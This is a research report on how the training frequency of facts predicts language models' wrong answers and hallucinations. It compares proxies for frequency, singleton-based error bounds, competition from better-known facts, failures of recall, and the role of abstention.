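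Mozafari and colleagues conclude that the models' judgments follow training exposure more closely than they follow Wikipedia popularity. Their correlations don't test this directly, because each one compares a measure with training counts, and none compares the judgments with page views.

Pairwise judgments require only a model's text output, so researchers can collect them from closed models such as Claude or GPT. Nobody outside the companies can check whether the judgments match those models' training counts as well as they do for OLMo. The judgments also come from the model being tested, which may rate an entity as unpopular because it has learned nothing about it. The judgment would then partly measure the model's knowledge instead of how often the entity appears in the training text.

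### Links and statements in a knowledge graph

A knowledge graph, such as Wikidata, is a database of facts that link entities. Counting the links or statements that involve an entity takes much less computation than searching a corpus. *Context versus Prior Knowledge in Language Models* (2024) used such counts alongside text frequency to study how easily a prompt changes a model's answer. The two measures gave similar-looking plots, but that doesn't show that they rank entities alike.

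He and colleagues found a rank correlation of only 0.255 between an entity's number of Wikidata statements and its count in Dolma, across all the entities in a large subset of Wikidata. They take this as a reason to count entities in the training text itself. But their text counts include ambiguous aliases, so the true correlation may well be higher.

Popularity measures also disagree with one another. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Popular Knowledge Propagates More Errors in LLM Knowledge Updating*, compared three of them for 35,868 entities:

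| Measures compared | Rank correlation |
|---|---|
| Page views and frequency in Wikipedia text | 0.351 |
| Links to the entity and frequency in Wikipedia text | 0.308 |
| Links to the entity and page views | 0.235 |

The measures agreed more closely on very common entities. Of the ten that appeared most often in Wikipedia text, eight were also in the top tenth by number of links, and the United States was first on both. ESPN and Dell Technologies, by contrast, each had at least 15 links but appeared only once in the text.

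That text was a sample of 200,000 articles, so some of the disagreement is probably noise. Writers also often shorten "Dell Technologies" to "Dell", so a count of the full name misses some mentions. The graph may be biased too, because its makers built it outwards from a set of starting facts, such as which company developed Minecraft, which may have given some subjects more links than others. Even so, two studies that used popularity measures this weakly related could easily disagree about which facts belong to the long tail.

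### The probability of a name

A model that has often encountered a name should find it less surprising. Abdallah, Ali and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Systematically Favor Popular Options*, measured this for 22 models by averaging the log-probability of each token in a name, given the tokens before it:

$$\text{familiarity} = \frac{1}{L}\sum_{k=1}^{L} \log P(t_k \mid t_1, \dots, t_{k-1})$$

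The rank correlation between this score and page views averaged 0.70, ranging from 0.51 for the smallest Qwen2.5 model to 0.85 for the 32-billion-parameter one. Deshmukh and colleagues placed names in sentences and found correlations of 0.72 to 0.90 between their probability and Google hits, using the same very mixed set of phrases as before.

Neither result shows how well name probability matches training counts, because two measures can each correlate strongly with page views but only weakly with each other. If, for the same entities, page views have a correlation of 0.70 with name probability and 0.755 with training counts, the correlation between name probability and training counts could be anything from about 0.06 to almost 1.

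The score also depends on the words and tokens that make up a name. Suppose one name is a single token with probability 0.001, and another has three tokens with probabilities 0.001, 0.9 and 0.9. Their scores are −6.9 and −2.4, so the second looks far more familiar, although its total probability is slightly lower. A name made of common words can also score well when almost nobody has written about its owner. Each written form of a name gets its own score, so David Guetta could look obscure under the pseudonym that Nishida and colleagues tested.

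Because it needs token probabilities, the method is mainly suitable for models that researchers can download.

### Predicting counts from representations

A linear formula can approximate how a model gets from subjects to answers. Merullo and colleagues tried to use the quality of these formulas to predict how often a term appeared in training. They mainly checked whether a formula gives the same answer as the model, such as "trumpet" for the instrument Miles Davis played, and whether researchers can use it to edit the model's internal representation of Davis so that the model answers "guitar" instead.

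They gave these measurements, along with the model's accuracy and the log-probability of the correct answer, to a random forest, which averages the predictions of many decision trees. They trained it on 23 relations, such as countries and their languages, tested it on the remaining one, and repeated this for each of the 24. For answers such as "The Beatles", about 70% of its predictions for OLMo 7B were within a factor of ten of the true count. When they left out the measurements of the linear formulas, the predictions were hardly better than guessing the average.

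To imitate a model with secret data, they trained the predictor on one model and tested it on another, adjusting for the amount of training text. The share of predictions within a factor of ten was:

| What is predicted | Trained on OLMo, tested on GPT-J | Trained on GPT-J, tested on OLMo |
|---|---|---|
| Answer count, using linear formulas | 65% | 49% |
| Answer count, always guessing the average | 31% | 41% |
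| Co-occurrence count, using linear formulas | 76% | 68% |
| Co-occurrence count, always guessing the average | 57% | 67% |

The predictor transfers fairly well from OLMo to GPT-J but only slightly from GPT-J to OLMo, where it beat the average by one percentage point. Co-occurrence counts, which are more useful for judging how obscure a fact is, look easier to predict only because they are tightly clustered.

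Individual predictions can be badly wrong. The predictor estimated that Australia occurs about 3 million times in GPT-J's training text, close to the true count of 3.6 million. But it estimated 974,550 occurrences of the constellation Boötes, which appears 2,817 times. For Princess Diana, who appears 27,094 times, it estimated 5,826 when the question was about Prince William's mother and 131 when it was about Prince Harry's.

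The method is also least suitable for rare facts. Good linear formulas formed consistently only when the subjects and answers of a relation appeared together in the training data at least 1,000 times on average for OLMo 7B, 2,000 for GPT-J and 4,000 for OLMo 1B. Below those levels, the quality of the formula is an unreliable signal. A tenfold error also matters a great deal for rare facts, where it could be the difference between three documents and 30.

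### Which substitutes work for rare facts?

Page views are probably good enough for sorting items into well-known and obscure. They can be collected without access to the model, and they separated the two extremes well for OLMo. A few broad groups are safer than an exact ranking, because differences in page views among obscure entities mean very little.

Researchers should rank obscure items against each other by counting the passages that mention both the subject and the answer in the largest open corpus they can search. This is the only substitute here with good evidence that it can measure how often a particular fact appears. It will still be noisy when the counts are small, and it may miss facts found only in the developer's private text.

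Pairwise judgments are a reasonable second choice, especially for closed models. But they rank entities, not facts, and a correlation of 0.31 is too low to support conclusions about individual items. There is no comparable evidence that knowledge-graph counts or name probability work for rare entities, and predictions from representations are too inaccurate.

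## Why would a rare fact be more likely to come out wrong?

A model may get a rare fact wrong because it never learned the fact, because a better-known answer displaces the right one, or because it stored the fact but fails to retrieve it. Missing knowledge seems to be the main problem for small models. For the strongest recent models, the main problem is probably retrieval, at least for facts on Wikipedia. The number of training passages that mention a fact is a natural measure of how much chance a model had to learn it, but a poorer guide to whether a better-known answer will displace it or retrieval will fail.

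A correlation between frequency and accuracy can't by itself establish any of these explanations, because questions about rare facts may also differ in other ways. For example, they may have more faulty answer keys, or their answers may be longer and more unusual names.

### Facts that follow no pattern

Nobody can work out a stranger's birthday from general knowledge. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) call such facts arbitrary in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*. They prove that, under certain conditions, a model's error rate on arbitrary facts is at least roughly the share of its training examples that are singletons, facts that appear exactly once. Kalai and Vempala proved an earlier version, without questions or abstentions, in *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023).

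The proof relies on the Good–Turing estimate, which uses the number of things seen only once to estimate how much remains unseen. If we collect 1,000 random sentences that each give somebody's birthday, and 200 of the people appear only once, the estimated chance that the next sentence will be about somebody new is 200/1,000, or 20%. We can see why by setting aside each sentence in turn and checking whether the other 999 mention the same person. They don't in exactly 200 cases, so 20% of the sentences would have been about somebody new if they had come after all the others.

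The 20% is a share of sentences, not of people. If the other 800 sentences are about 150 people, 57% of the people in the collection appear only once, but the estimate is still 20%. The unseen 20% may also be spread over a huge number of people whom writers rarely mention, so a test that picks people at random will contain a much larger share of unseen facts than one that picks them in proportion to how often writers mention them.

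Kalai and colleagues assume that the training text contains no false answers and that there is only one way to write each answer. The right answer to each question is equally likely to be any of the possible ones and is unrelated to the answers to other questions. Test questions come up as often as they do in the training text. With a probability of at least 99%, the model's error rate is then at least

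$$s - \frac{2}{E} - \frac{35 + 6\ln N}{\sqrt{N}} - \delta$$

Here $s$ is the number of singletons divided by the number of training examples $N$, and $E$ is the number of possible wrong answers (364 for a birthday). The last term, $\delta$, measures how badly calibrated the model is. A weather forecaster is calibrated if it rains on about 30% of the days when they forecast a 30% chance of rain, and $\delta$ uses a weaker version of this condition.

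With a singleton rate of 20%, 100 million examples and perfect calibration, the model must get at least 18% of the answers wrong. With 1,000 examples, the third term is 2.4, so the formula gives no useful minimum for the error rate.

The proof compares generating answers with the easier task of sorting true statements from an equal number of random false ones. The model can sort them by accepting any statement it gives a probability above $1/E$. If a person is missing from the training text, the model would be the same whatever their true birthday was, so on average it misclassifies half of the statements about that birthday. Kalai and colleagues show that the error rate in generating answers is at least about twice the error rate in sorting. Twice one half is one, so a calibrated model gets nearly all of the unseen 20% wrong.

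A model need not get the singletons wrong. The supplement to *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* describes a calibrated model that remembers every answer it has seen and picks at random for the rest. It answers the singletons correctly and gets about 20% of questions wrong, all about people it has never read about. For a model with perfect memory, only the first appearance of a fact matters. Accuracy can rise gradually with a fact's frequency only if memory is imperfect, for example if the model partly forgets the fact between appearances, as Chang and colleagues measured.

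Models rarely hallucinate about the capitals of countries, which all appear many times in training data. But they are notorious for inventing references to books and articles, even though most publications are mentioned several times, for example on the author's web page and in other papers. Kalai and colleagues suggest that a neural network may be worse than a database at storing titles, and frequency would not predict errors of that kind.

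The link with singletons is also weaker when facts follow a pattern. Uzunoglu, Revsine and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing the Scientific Discovery Capacity of LLMs to Their Training Data*, trained models to propose chemical formulas with given properties and changes to DNA sequences. Models trained on data with a higher share of singletons made more correct proposals that were absent from their training data. In such fields, a statement the model has never seen can be a good guess, and the same should apply to some test questions. If 20% of questions are about the country of birth of people the model has never seen, but it can guess the country correctly from the name 70% of the time, these questions add 6 percentage points to its error rate instead of 20.

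### Why abstention breaks the link

A model that outputs "I don't know" for everyone absent from its training text makes no errors, however many singletons that text contains. The formula allows this because such a model is badly calibrated. The term $\delta$ is the difference between how often the model's own responses have a high probability (above $1/E$) and how often real training examples do. Suppose the training text always gives a date, and 20% of questions are about unseen people. The model assigns a probability of 100% to every response it gives, including the abstentions, so all of its responses have a high probability. Only 80% of the training examples do, because the model assigns zero probability to the true dates of the unseen people. The difference of 20 percentage points cancels the singleton rate, and the lower limit on errors falls to zero.

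*Innovation* (2026) reaches a similar result without calibration. Its lower bound on hallucination depends on how often a model makes statements it did not see in training. If one in 365 of these statements is true, a model that makes them 20% of the time will hallucinate in 19.9% of its output on average. The lower bound is zero for a model that never makes them.

Base models, which have only learned to predict text, tend to be well calibrated. Kalai and colleagues explain that if scaling all of a model's high probabilities up or down would improve its predictions, ordinary training would make that change. Later training to follow instructions optimizes for other things and can disturb the calibration. In a 2023 OpenAI comparison, GPT-4 was well calibrated on multiple-choice questions before reinforcement learning and less so afterwards. Kalai and colleagues therefore regard hallucination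 as inevitable only for base models, and according to OpenAI's summary of their work, models can avoid it by declining to answer.

Adding examples of "I don't know" to the training text doesn't stop a base model from inventing facts. The model learns how often writers say they don't know, which depends on what the writers know rather than what the model has learned. If writers say "I don't know" in 10% of the text about birthdays, a calibrated model can give that answer 10% of the time and still invent dates the rest of the time.

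Rarity should therefore predict which questions a model fails to answer correctly, but it should predict invented answers only if the model tends to guess.

### A controlled test with small models

Miao and Kearns (2025), in *Hallucination, Monofacts, and Miscalibration*, tested the relationship by controlling how often each fact appeared. They first used bigram models, which choose each item from the previous item alone. Each model learned from 10,000 film records listing an actor, a co-star, a film, a director, a genre and a year, and then generated 10,000 new records. These models can easily combine a real actor with somebody else's film. As the share of singletons (facts that appeared only once) rose from 0 to 100%, the hallucination rate rose from about 0 to about 50% in a roughly straight line. Miscalibration also rose, which is how a 50% hallucination rate can be compatible with a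 100% singleton rate.

They then fine-tuned (trained further) versions of T5 and GPT-2 on invented biographies. Models trained on sets with fewer singletons again hallucinated less, and they learned faster. But every training set had the same number of examples, so a set with fewer singletons also contained fewer different people. With a singleton rate of 15.5%, 10,000 examples can include at most about 5,800 different biographies, compared with almost 10,000 at the highest rate. Having less to memorise may explain part of the improvement.

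Miao and Kearns also deliberately miscalibrated some models by repeating a small part of the training data. Repeating 5% of the biographies ten times near the end of training reduced hallucination in the smaller T5 by about 40%. In GPT-2, which is closer in design to current chatbots, late repetition increased hallucination, while early repetition reduced it by 8–10%.

The hallucination rate in this experiment came from biographies that the models generated freely. A model can lower that rate by writing about the people it has learned best, but a test question specifies the person. When Miao and Kearns asked for particular facts, the late repetition left T5's accuracy about the same, even though its hallucination rate fell sharply. Repetition therefore seems to have changed which facts the model stated more than how many it had learned.

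### Competition from better-known facts

In *The Law of Knowledge Overshadowing*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025) describe how a common association can suppress a rarer one with similar wording. For example, when DeepSeek-V3 was asked who wrote a paper called "Scaling Laws vs Model Architectures", it named Kaplan, the lead author of a much more famous paper on scaling laws. They argue that this can happen even if the training text is entirely true and the suppressed fact isn't especially rare.

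To measure the effect, they trained models on pairs of statement types that share most of their words but have different answers. In one set, five statements about events had the location "Dubai" and one had "Istanbul". A model that has learned "Dubai" too strongly will also give it for the Istanbul event. Zhang and colleagues divided the rate of such errors by the rate at which the model correctly recalled the commoner answer. If $P$ is the number of commoner statements for each rarer one, the resulting ratio $R$ followed

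$$R = \alpha \log\frac{P}{P_c}$$

where $\alpha$ and $P_c$ are constants fitted to the results. Each doubling of $P$ therefore adds the same amount to $R$. They tested values of $P$ from 2 to 100. In the examples they give, the rarer statement appears once, whether it has two rivals or five, so the errors increase even though the rarer fact is no rarer in absolute terms.

The fitted formulas were then used to predict errors in models fine-tuned on invented facts, and the predictions were off by 8% on average. This is quite accurate, but the fine-tuning data had the same artificial structure of matched pairs. In real text it is hard to decide which facts compete with which. For OLMo, a model trained on real text, the paper shows only a handful of prompts. When OLMo was asked for outstanding male nurses, its answers included footballers and a woman, although the rarer side of that comparison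 had 5,124 mentions, against 112,177 for the more common side. Such cases suggest that models can also get fairly common facts wrong when a competing fact is more common, but there are too few cases to show how often.

In experiments with models of up to 13 billion parameters, larger models made more of these errors. *Predictable Confabulations* (2026), however, found that factual recall improves with model size and topic frequency. Both findings could be true if a larger model stores more facts overall but is also more likely to give the common answer when two prompts are nearly identical.

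Prompts that give a familiar word a temporary new meaning provide indirect support. *Persistent Priors, Preserved Targets* (2026) found that the usual meaning interfered in all 11 open-weight model settings tested. In control tests, a stronger ordinary preference for the competing answer predicted more interference.

### Stored but not recalled

In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (2026), Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues tried to separate facts that a model has never stored from facts it has stored but can't retrieve. They took 2,150 facts from Wikipedia (for example, Oasis played their first gig at the Boardwalk club) and collected more than 4 million responses from 13 models.

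To test storage, which they call encoding, the researchers gave the model the text that comes before the fact in the Wikipedia article, typically about 100 words. In one task, the model had to continue the text with the missing name or date. In the other, a question replaced the last sentence. The model answered each task eight times without thinking (writing out intermediate steps before the answer). A fact counted as encoded if, on at least one task, more than half of the gradable answers were right.

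To test recall, they asked four questions without the article text. Two followed the order of the original text ("Where did Oasis play their first gig?") and two reversed it ("Which band played its first gig at the Boardwalk?"). They counted a model as knowing the fact only if more than half of its answers to each of the four questions were right, the same threshold as before.

GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro encoded 95–98% of the facts, but without thinking they failed to recall 26–34%. The effect of rarity was mostly on recall. These are the results for Gemini 3 Pro, with rarity measured by the page views of the article:

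| | Most viewed fifth | Least viewed fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Facts encoded | 99.5% | 94.5% |
| Encoded facts recalled without thinking | 84.6% | 63.3% |
| Encoded facts recalled with thinking | 95.9% | 83.4% |

Multiplying the first two rows shows that the model recalled about 84% of the popular facts and 60% of the rare ones without thinking. Encoding rare facts as reliably as popular ones would raise the 60% only to 63%, while recalling the encoded ones as reliably would raise it to 80%.

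Gemma 3 failed to encode 85% of the facts at 1 billion parameters and 23% at 27 billion, so a small model's errors on rare facts are much more likely than a large model's to come from missing knowledge.

The scoring rules exaggerate the contrast between encoding and recall, because a model needs to pass only one encoding task but all four recall questions. If a model had a 90% chance of passing each test on a popular fact and an 80% chance on a rare one, and the tests were independent, it would encode 99% of the popular facts and 96% of the rare ones, but recall only 66% and 41%. These made-up figures resemble the real results, even though the example assumes that retrieval without the article is no harder. Real tests of the same fact are surely not independent, which makes the distortion smaller. GPT-5 also recalled only 82.9% of encoded facts when Calderon and colleagues considered only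 the questions in the original order, so the recall problem is probably real, but its size is uncertain.

The encoding figures may also be too high. A model might guess some answers from the hundred words of context instead of recalling them, although the researchers tried to exclude guessable facts. Facts that appear in a Wikipedia article are also fairly prominent, so the 95–98% figures may not hold for a fact that appears only in the minutes of a town meeting.

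The effect of thinking before answering gives some further evidence that models store facts they fail to recall. With thinking, models trained to use it recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known, compared with at most 20% of those not encoded. Since the questions don't require several steps of reasoning, Calderon and colleagues conclude that thinking mainly helps the model find a stored answer. Thinking also made the models' answers more consistent, which counts against the idea that it merely produces more varied guesses.

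Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026), in *On the Tip of the Tongue*, found support with a different method. They supplied the first token of the correct answer and let the model finish. For answers of at least two tokens, this corrected between a fifth and a half of the errors in each of 16 open models. A token can be a whole word, so the cue gives away part of the answer. But random tokens lowered accuracy, and models continued a correct beginning more confidently than an incorrect one that was equally probable and of the same type. This suggests that the models have some knowledge of the answer beyond what the cue provides.

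The cue corrected about two thirds of errors when the right first token had been the model's second to fifth choice, but less than a third when that token had ranked below the top thousand. In many recall failures, therefore, the model may have stored the right answer but started on a more familiar one. Sok and colleagues didn't compare rare and popular facts, so their experiment can't show whether this explains why models recall rare facts less often.

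### Which difficulty measures should work?

If missing knowledge causes most errors, co-occurrence counts should predict them well. Differences in count should matter most among facts with very low counts, where each extra passage helps most. Page views should predict errors less well, because they are the same for every fact about an entity. Counts should also predict errors better for birthdays than for countries of birth, which a model can often guess.

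Dividing the co-occurrence count for the strongest wrong answer by the count for the right one would measure difficulty better than the right answer's count alone. Suppose two films each appear with their directors in 50 passages, but the second also appears in 5,000 passages with a famous actor who has directed other films. The right answers have the same count, but the overshadowing results suggest that a model is more likely to get the second film's director wrong. The strongest wrong answer is hard to identify without first looking at the models' errors. Expert ratings could help, because a specialist may know which famous name people tend to confuse with the right one.

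If retrieval is the problem, counting passages can't fully measure how hard a question is. "Oasis" and "Boardwalk" appear together in the same number of passages whichever one the question asks for, but GPT-5 recalled 82.9% of encoded facts in the original direction and 74% in reverse. Fitted difficulty can reflect this difference because it is estimated from answers to the question as asked. It also depends on whether the models used thinking. Thinking helped Gemini 3 Pro more on rare facts than on popular ones, so difficulties fitted without it may make rare facts look harder than they are for models that use it.

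Fitted difficulty should do fairly well under all of these explanations, so its success would not help decide between them. A stronger test would check whether counts still predict errors among facts that a model has demonstrably stored. If they do, frequency must affect more than whether the model learned the fact.

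## Which measure best predicts hallucination?

Most of the evidence is about wrong answers rather than hallucinations. Fitted difficulty is probably the best predictor of wrong answers, followed by co-occurrence counts, although no study found for this report compares them on the same factual questions. When a model can say "I don't know", whether it hallucinates also depends on how readily it does so, which none of the measures predicts well.

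### Co-occurrence counts and wrong answers

The classic evidence for frequency comes from Kandpal and colleagues, who compared models' accuracy on TriviaQA with the number of training documents that mention both the subject and the answer. BLOOM-176B, an open model from 2022, answered about 25% of questions correctly with ten such documents and more than 55% with 10,000. The GPT-Neo models followed the same trend, as did results on a second set of questions, Natural Questions. The study counted any response that didn't match an accepted answer as an error, so these results are about wrong answers. Abstentions were probably rare, because the prompt showed the models four example questions that all had answers.

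Confusing wording does not seem to explain why questions about rare facts are harder for models, at least on Natural Questions. People were most accurate there on the questions with the fewest relevant documents, which suggests that those questions were clear. They had a Wikipedia page in front of them, so their accuracy doesn't show how well people know rare facts.

Kandpal and colleagues also tested whether having more relevant documents in the training data causes higher accuracy. They trained a model with 4.8 billion parameters on the C4 corpus, picked 100 trivia questions from each frequency band, deleted every document relevant to them (about 30% of the corpus) and trained a second model on the rest. Accuracy fell sharply on questions that originally had many relevant documents. It hardly changed on questions that originally had few, because the first model already got most of those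 wrong. The second model also trained for 30% fewer steps, but this made it only slightly worse overall, so it can't explain the sharp falls.

The experiment is good evidence that a model needs relevant text to learn a fact. It is weaker evidence that document counts can rank rare facts against each other, because it compared having all the relevant documents with having none and did not test smaller differences, such as three documents versus 30.

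*LMEnt* compares five possible predictors of accuracy on PopQA, a set of questions mostly about obscure entities: the number of training passages that mention the subject, the answer or both, and the Wikipedia page views of the subject and of the answer. For the main model, which had a billion parameters, the number of passages that mention both correlated most strongly with accuracy. The pattern was similar for models trained on more than Wikipedia. The models had to complete sentences such as "Funny or Die Presents airs on the TV network", so the study again measures wrong answers, with no separate category for abstentions.

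These conditions are close to ideal for counting, because *LMEnt* had the exact training text and tracked entities through it. The correlation may also come largely from the gap between common and rare facts. The *LMEnt* models correctly answered up to 66% of the questions whose subject and answer often appeared together, but only 7.4% of all questions. Larger models did better on facts that appeared in at least 100 passages, but size made little difference for rarer facts.

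Even accurate frequency counts left a lot unexplained. Between saved versions, the billion-parameter model learned 8% of the facts that had appeared at most ten times in that stretch of training and forgot 5.2% of those that had appeared more than 1,000 times.

### Model size and topic frequency

*Predictable Confabulations* combines frequency with model size in one formula. The researchers asked 38 models for ten scholarly references on each of 24 topics, from climate change to preventing school dropout in rural areas. Each reference got a score from 0 to 1 for how well its details matched a real publication and how relevant that publication was. For 16 models with known sizes, the best-fitting formula was

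$$\text{quality} = \sigma(1.48 \log_{10} P + 0.46 \log_{10} S - 5.19), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

where $P$ is the number of parameters in billions and $S$ is the number of works on the topic in OpenAlex, a database of scholarly publications. For a model with 70 billion parameters, the formula predicts a quality of 0.58 on climate change, which has about 1.2 million works, and 0.15 on rural school dropout, which has 32. Making a model ten times larger raises the predicted quality as much as making the topic about 1,600 times more common.

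The formula explains 60% of the variance in quality across the 384 combinations of model and topic. Model size alone explains 42%, and topic frequency adds 18 percentage points. Only the frequency part helps rank questions for a single model, since the model's size is the same for every question. The median rank correlation between topic frequency and quality within a model was 0.55 across 38 models.

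The paper also reports that the variance explained rises to 74–94% within individual model families. That range is much less impressive than it sounds, because each family has only three to six models, and a straight line through three unrelated points explains half of the variance on average. The fits also seem to describe how average quality rises with size.

$S$ is only a rough substitute for how often a fact appears in training text, because it counts publications instead and gives every paper on climate change the same value. The models could also name any paper on a topic, and they tended to name famous ones. The correct references from Llama 3.1 8B had a median of 2,419 citations, compared with 806 for the 405-billion-parameter version. Differences in fame within a topic therefore matter too, but the formula omits them.

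A low score here usually means an invented or garbled reference, so of the frequency studies, this one comes closest to testing hallucination. Llama 3.2 1B, for example, gave nine references on political science, eight of which were the same book by Robert Dahl with different years. But the prompt required ten references and no commentary, and only one of the 912 combinations of model and topic produced a refusal. The results show how often models invent references when told to provide them, and could be quite different if the models were free to decline.

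Extrapolating from such formulas is risky. The researchers estimate that a quality of 0.90 on rural school dropout would take about 50 trillion parameters. The rounded coefficients above give about 33 trillion, and both figures are around a hundred times the size of the largest model in the fit. An earlier extrapolation already looks far too pessimistic. Kandpal and colleagues estimated from BLOOM that competitive accuracy on rare questions might take a quadrillion parameters. In Calderon and colleagues' test, however, Gemini 3 Pro recalled about 60% of the least-viewed Wikipedia facts without a reasoning step.

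### Why averages are easier to predict than single questions

Suppose a test has equal numbers of questions in four frequency groups, with invented accuracies that resemble BLOOM's:

| Relevant documents | 10 | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 25% | 35% | 45% | 55% |

Ordering the groups by frequency also orders them by accuracy (rank correlation of 1). But frequency poorly predicts which individual questions the model gets wrong. Its AUROC is 0.63, and it explains about 5% of the variance in whether answers are right or wrong.

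The two results differ because averaging hides most of the other factors that make a question easy or hard. A model may guess one obscure fact from a name, but give a more famous wrong answer when asked about another. Across a large group of questions, these differences mostly cancel out, so the averages follow frequency closely.

In *Predictable Confabulations*, model size explains 79% of the variance when each of the 16 models has a single average score, but only 42% when each model has a separate score for every topic. Each topic score is still an average of up to ten references, so the formula would almost certainly explain less of the variation between single references.

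A chart of averages can therefore show a steep line even when frequency predicts errors on individual questions only weakly. Evaluators can rely on frequency to estimate how much worse a model is on rare facts in general, but much less to predict whether it will get a particular question wrong.

### Phrase counts and the model's own probabilities

Zhang and colleagues tested prediction for single questions, using counts of short runs of tokens in the RedPajama corpus. They asked RedPajama-INCITE-7B questions from three datasets and checked how well the counts separated right answers from wrong ones. On the two open-ended datasets, TriviaQA and NQ-Open, counts of the phrases in the question had an AUROC of about 0.6. On CoQA, where the model can read the answer in a passage, the counts had no measurable predictive value. The researchers use "hallucination" for any answer that doesn't match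 the reference, which in this report is a wrong answer.

An AUROC of 0.6 probably understates how well frequency can predict hallucination, because phrase counts depend heavily on how a question is worded. About 44% of the five-token sequences in the NQ-Open questions never occur in the 1.3 trillion tokens of RedPajama, and many of the missing phrases, such as "asked king to send him", don't concern anything obscure. Counting passages that mention both the subject and the answer would be a fairer test.

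The best single predictor of hallucination was the average log-probability that the model assigned to the tokens of its own answer. This value is available only after the model has answered, and it differs from model to model, so it doesn't measure the question's difficulty. It is still a useful baseline, because a difficulty score that adds nothing to it is of little use for detecting errors.

To test what the counts add, Zhang and colleagues trained simple classifiers on sets in which half of the answers were wrong, so guessing would score 50%. These are the accuracies of small decision trees, first with only the answer's log-probability and then with phrase counts and the log-probability of the question as well:

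| Dataset | Answer probability only | With the extra information |
|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 77.3% | 78.1% |
| CoQA | 71.2% | 72.8% |
| NQ-Open | 58.8% | 72.7% |

The gains on the first two datasets are tiny. The gain on NQ-Open is large, but the reported scores are consistent with test sets of only 33 questions, and a single cut-off on the answer's probability scored 64.2%, better than the first tree. Some of the benefit on NQ-Open may also come from detecting failures unrelated to obscurity. One tree that used counts isolated 57 bad outputs, and in the published examples the model had written "Q:" instead of an answer.

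### Popular wrong answers

Frequency might predict errors better if it took the competing answers into account. Abdallah and colleagues built a multiple-choice test in which the question and the right answer stay the same but the popularity of the wrong options changes, as measured by Wikipedia page views. These are accuracies on questions from the MuSiQue dataset:

| Model | Random wrong options | One very popular, two moderately | All more popular than the right answer | All less popular |
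|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.9% | 40.3% | 45.5% | 44.9% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 41.0% | 34.8% | 42.0% | 41.8% |
| DeepSeek-V2-Lite | 31.2% | 27.3% | 31.1% | 30.9% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 29.3% | 26.1% | 33.6% | 31.0% |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | 65.1% | | 58.7% | 67.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 62.8% | | 55.4% | 64.6% |

The paper emphasises a correlation of −0.89 between the popularity of the option a model chose and whether it was right. That figure comes from the version in which every wrong option is more popular than the right one, so the correlation would be strongly negative even for a model that chose at random.

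Comparing accuracy between versions is a better test, and the results are mixed. When all the wrong options were more popular than the right answer, rather than less popular, the four small models did about as well or slightly better, while Claude and Gemini did about nine percentage points worse. Mixing one very popular wrong option with two moderately popular ones lowered the small models' accuracy by three to six points. The researchers suggest that some world-famous names are easy to rule out because they have little to do with the question. A wrong option's relevance may therefore matter as much as its popularity.

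On questions that five small models had answered correctly without any options, the models were right only 52% of the time when they had to choose between the right answer and three wrong answers that were more popular. The popularity of the wrong answers may have caused these errors, but so may the multiple-choice format, which required the models to pick a letter.

*Question Difficulty Estimation for Large Language Models via Answer Plausibility Scoring* (2026) estimates a question's difficulty from the plausibility of its candidate answers. The method generates the candidates, scores how plausible each one is, and adjusts the scores for the candidates' Wikipedia page views. The difficulty score is the entropy of the adjusted scores, which is high when many answers are about equally plausible. For example, four candidates with probabilities of 97%, 1%, 1% and 1% have an entropy of 0.24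 bits, while four with 25% each have an entropy of 2 bits. The method is meant to flag questions with a high risk of fabricated or incorrect answers. It is likely to underestimate the difficulty of questions about widespread myths, because a question with one very convincing wrong answer has low entropy and would look easy.

### Fitted difficulty on unseen models

Fitted difficulty reflects rarity, plausible wrong answers and awkward wording, so in principle it should predict errors better than a count. The most direct evidence comes from Kordi and colleagues, who sorted the questions in each of their datasets into ten equal bins by fitted difficulty. They tested two Qwen3 models, with 4 billion and 30 billion parameters, whose answers were not used in the fit. Accuracy fell consistently from the easiest bin to the hardest.

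This avoids the simplest form of circularity, in which a model's mistakes are used to predict those same mistakes. But the thousands of models in the fit very likely included many earlier versions of Qwen, which may share its errors. Refitting with a random quarter of the models gave almost exactly the same order of questions (ρ of at least 0.998), but that quarter would contain about the same mix of model families, so the result doesn't rule out shared errors.

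These results are also averages over bins of about 75 to 1,200 questions each, so the smooth decline across bins doesn't show how well fitted difficulty predicts errors on single questions. BLOOM's rising curve has the same limitation for frequency. The outcome measured was again whether an answer was wrong, and the datasets mostly test science, mathematics and reasoning rather than recall of isolated facts.

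I found no study that fits an IRT model to short factual questions and then predicts hallucinations by new language models. The choice of IRT model could matter a lot for such questions. When Kordi and colleagues tried a version with four parameters per question, it placed questions that no language model could answer near the middle of the difficulty scale. That would seriously distort the difficulty estimates in a test of rare facts.

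*What Makes Something Hard(er)?* (2026) tries to explain in words what makes questions hard for language models. It estimates difficulty by fitting a Rasch model to many models' answers, then gives a language model contrasting sets of hard and easy questions and asks for hypotheses about what separates them. It keeps the hypotheses that best explain the difficulty of held-out questions. Applying this method to a factual test could show whether fitted difficulty mainly measures rarity or whether rarity is only one of several things it measures.

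### When a model can decline to answer

A model hallucinates on a question only if it would get the answer wrong and answers anyway. The chance of a hallucination is therefore

$$P(\text{would be wrong}) \times P(\text{answers} \mid \text{would be wrong})$$

Difficulty measures are designed to predict the first factor. The second can move in the opposite direction, as in this invented example:

| | Well-known facts | Less-known facts | Obscure facts |
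|---|---|---|---|
| Would be wrong if forced to answer | 10% | 50% | 90% |
| Answers anyway when it would be wrong | 90% | 60% | 10% |
| Hallucinates | 9% | 30% | 9% |

Frequency puts the three groups in perfect order for wrong answers but has a rank correlation of zero with hallucination. The model is most dangerous on facts of middling obscurity, where it has learned enough to be confident but not enough to be right. (Abstention also breaks the link between hallucination and singletons, for much the same reason.)

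In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) studied when models choose to abstain. They turned 1,000 SimpleQA questions into four-option multiple-choice questions. When GPT-4o had to choose an answer, it was right 63.7% of the time. When it could also abstain, and the prompt warned that some questions might have no correct option, it answered 30.0% of the questions correctly and 13.4% incorrectly, and abstained on 56.6%.

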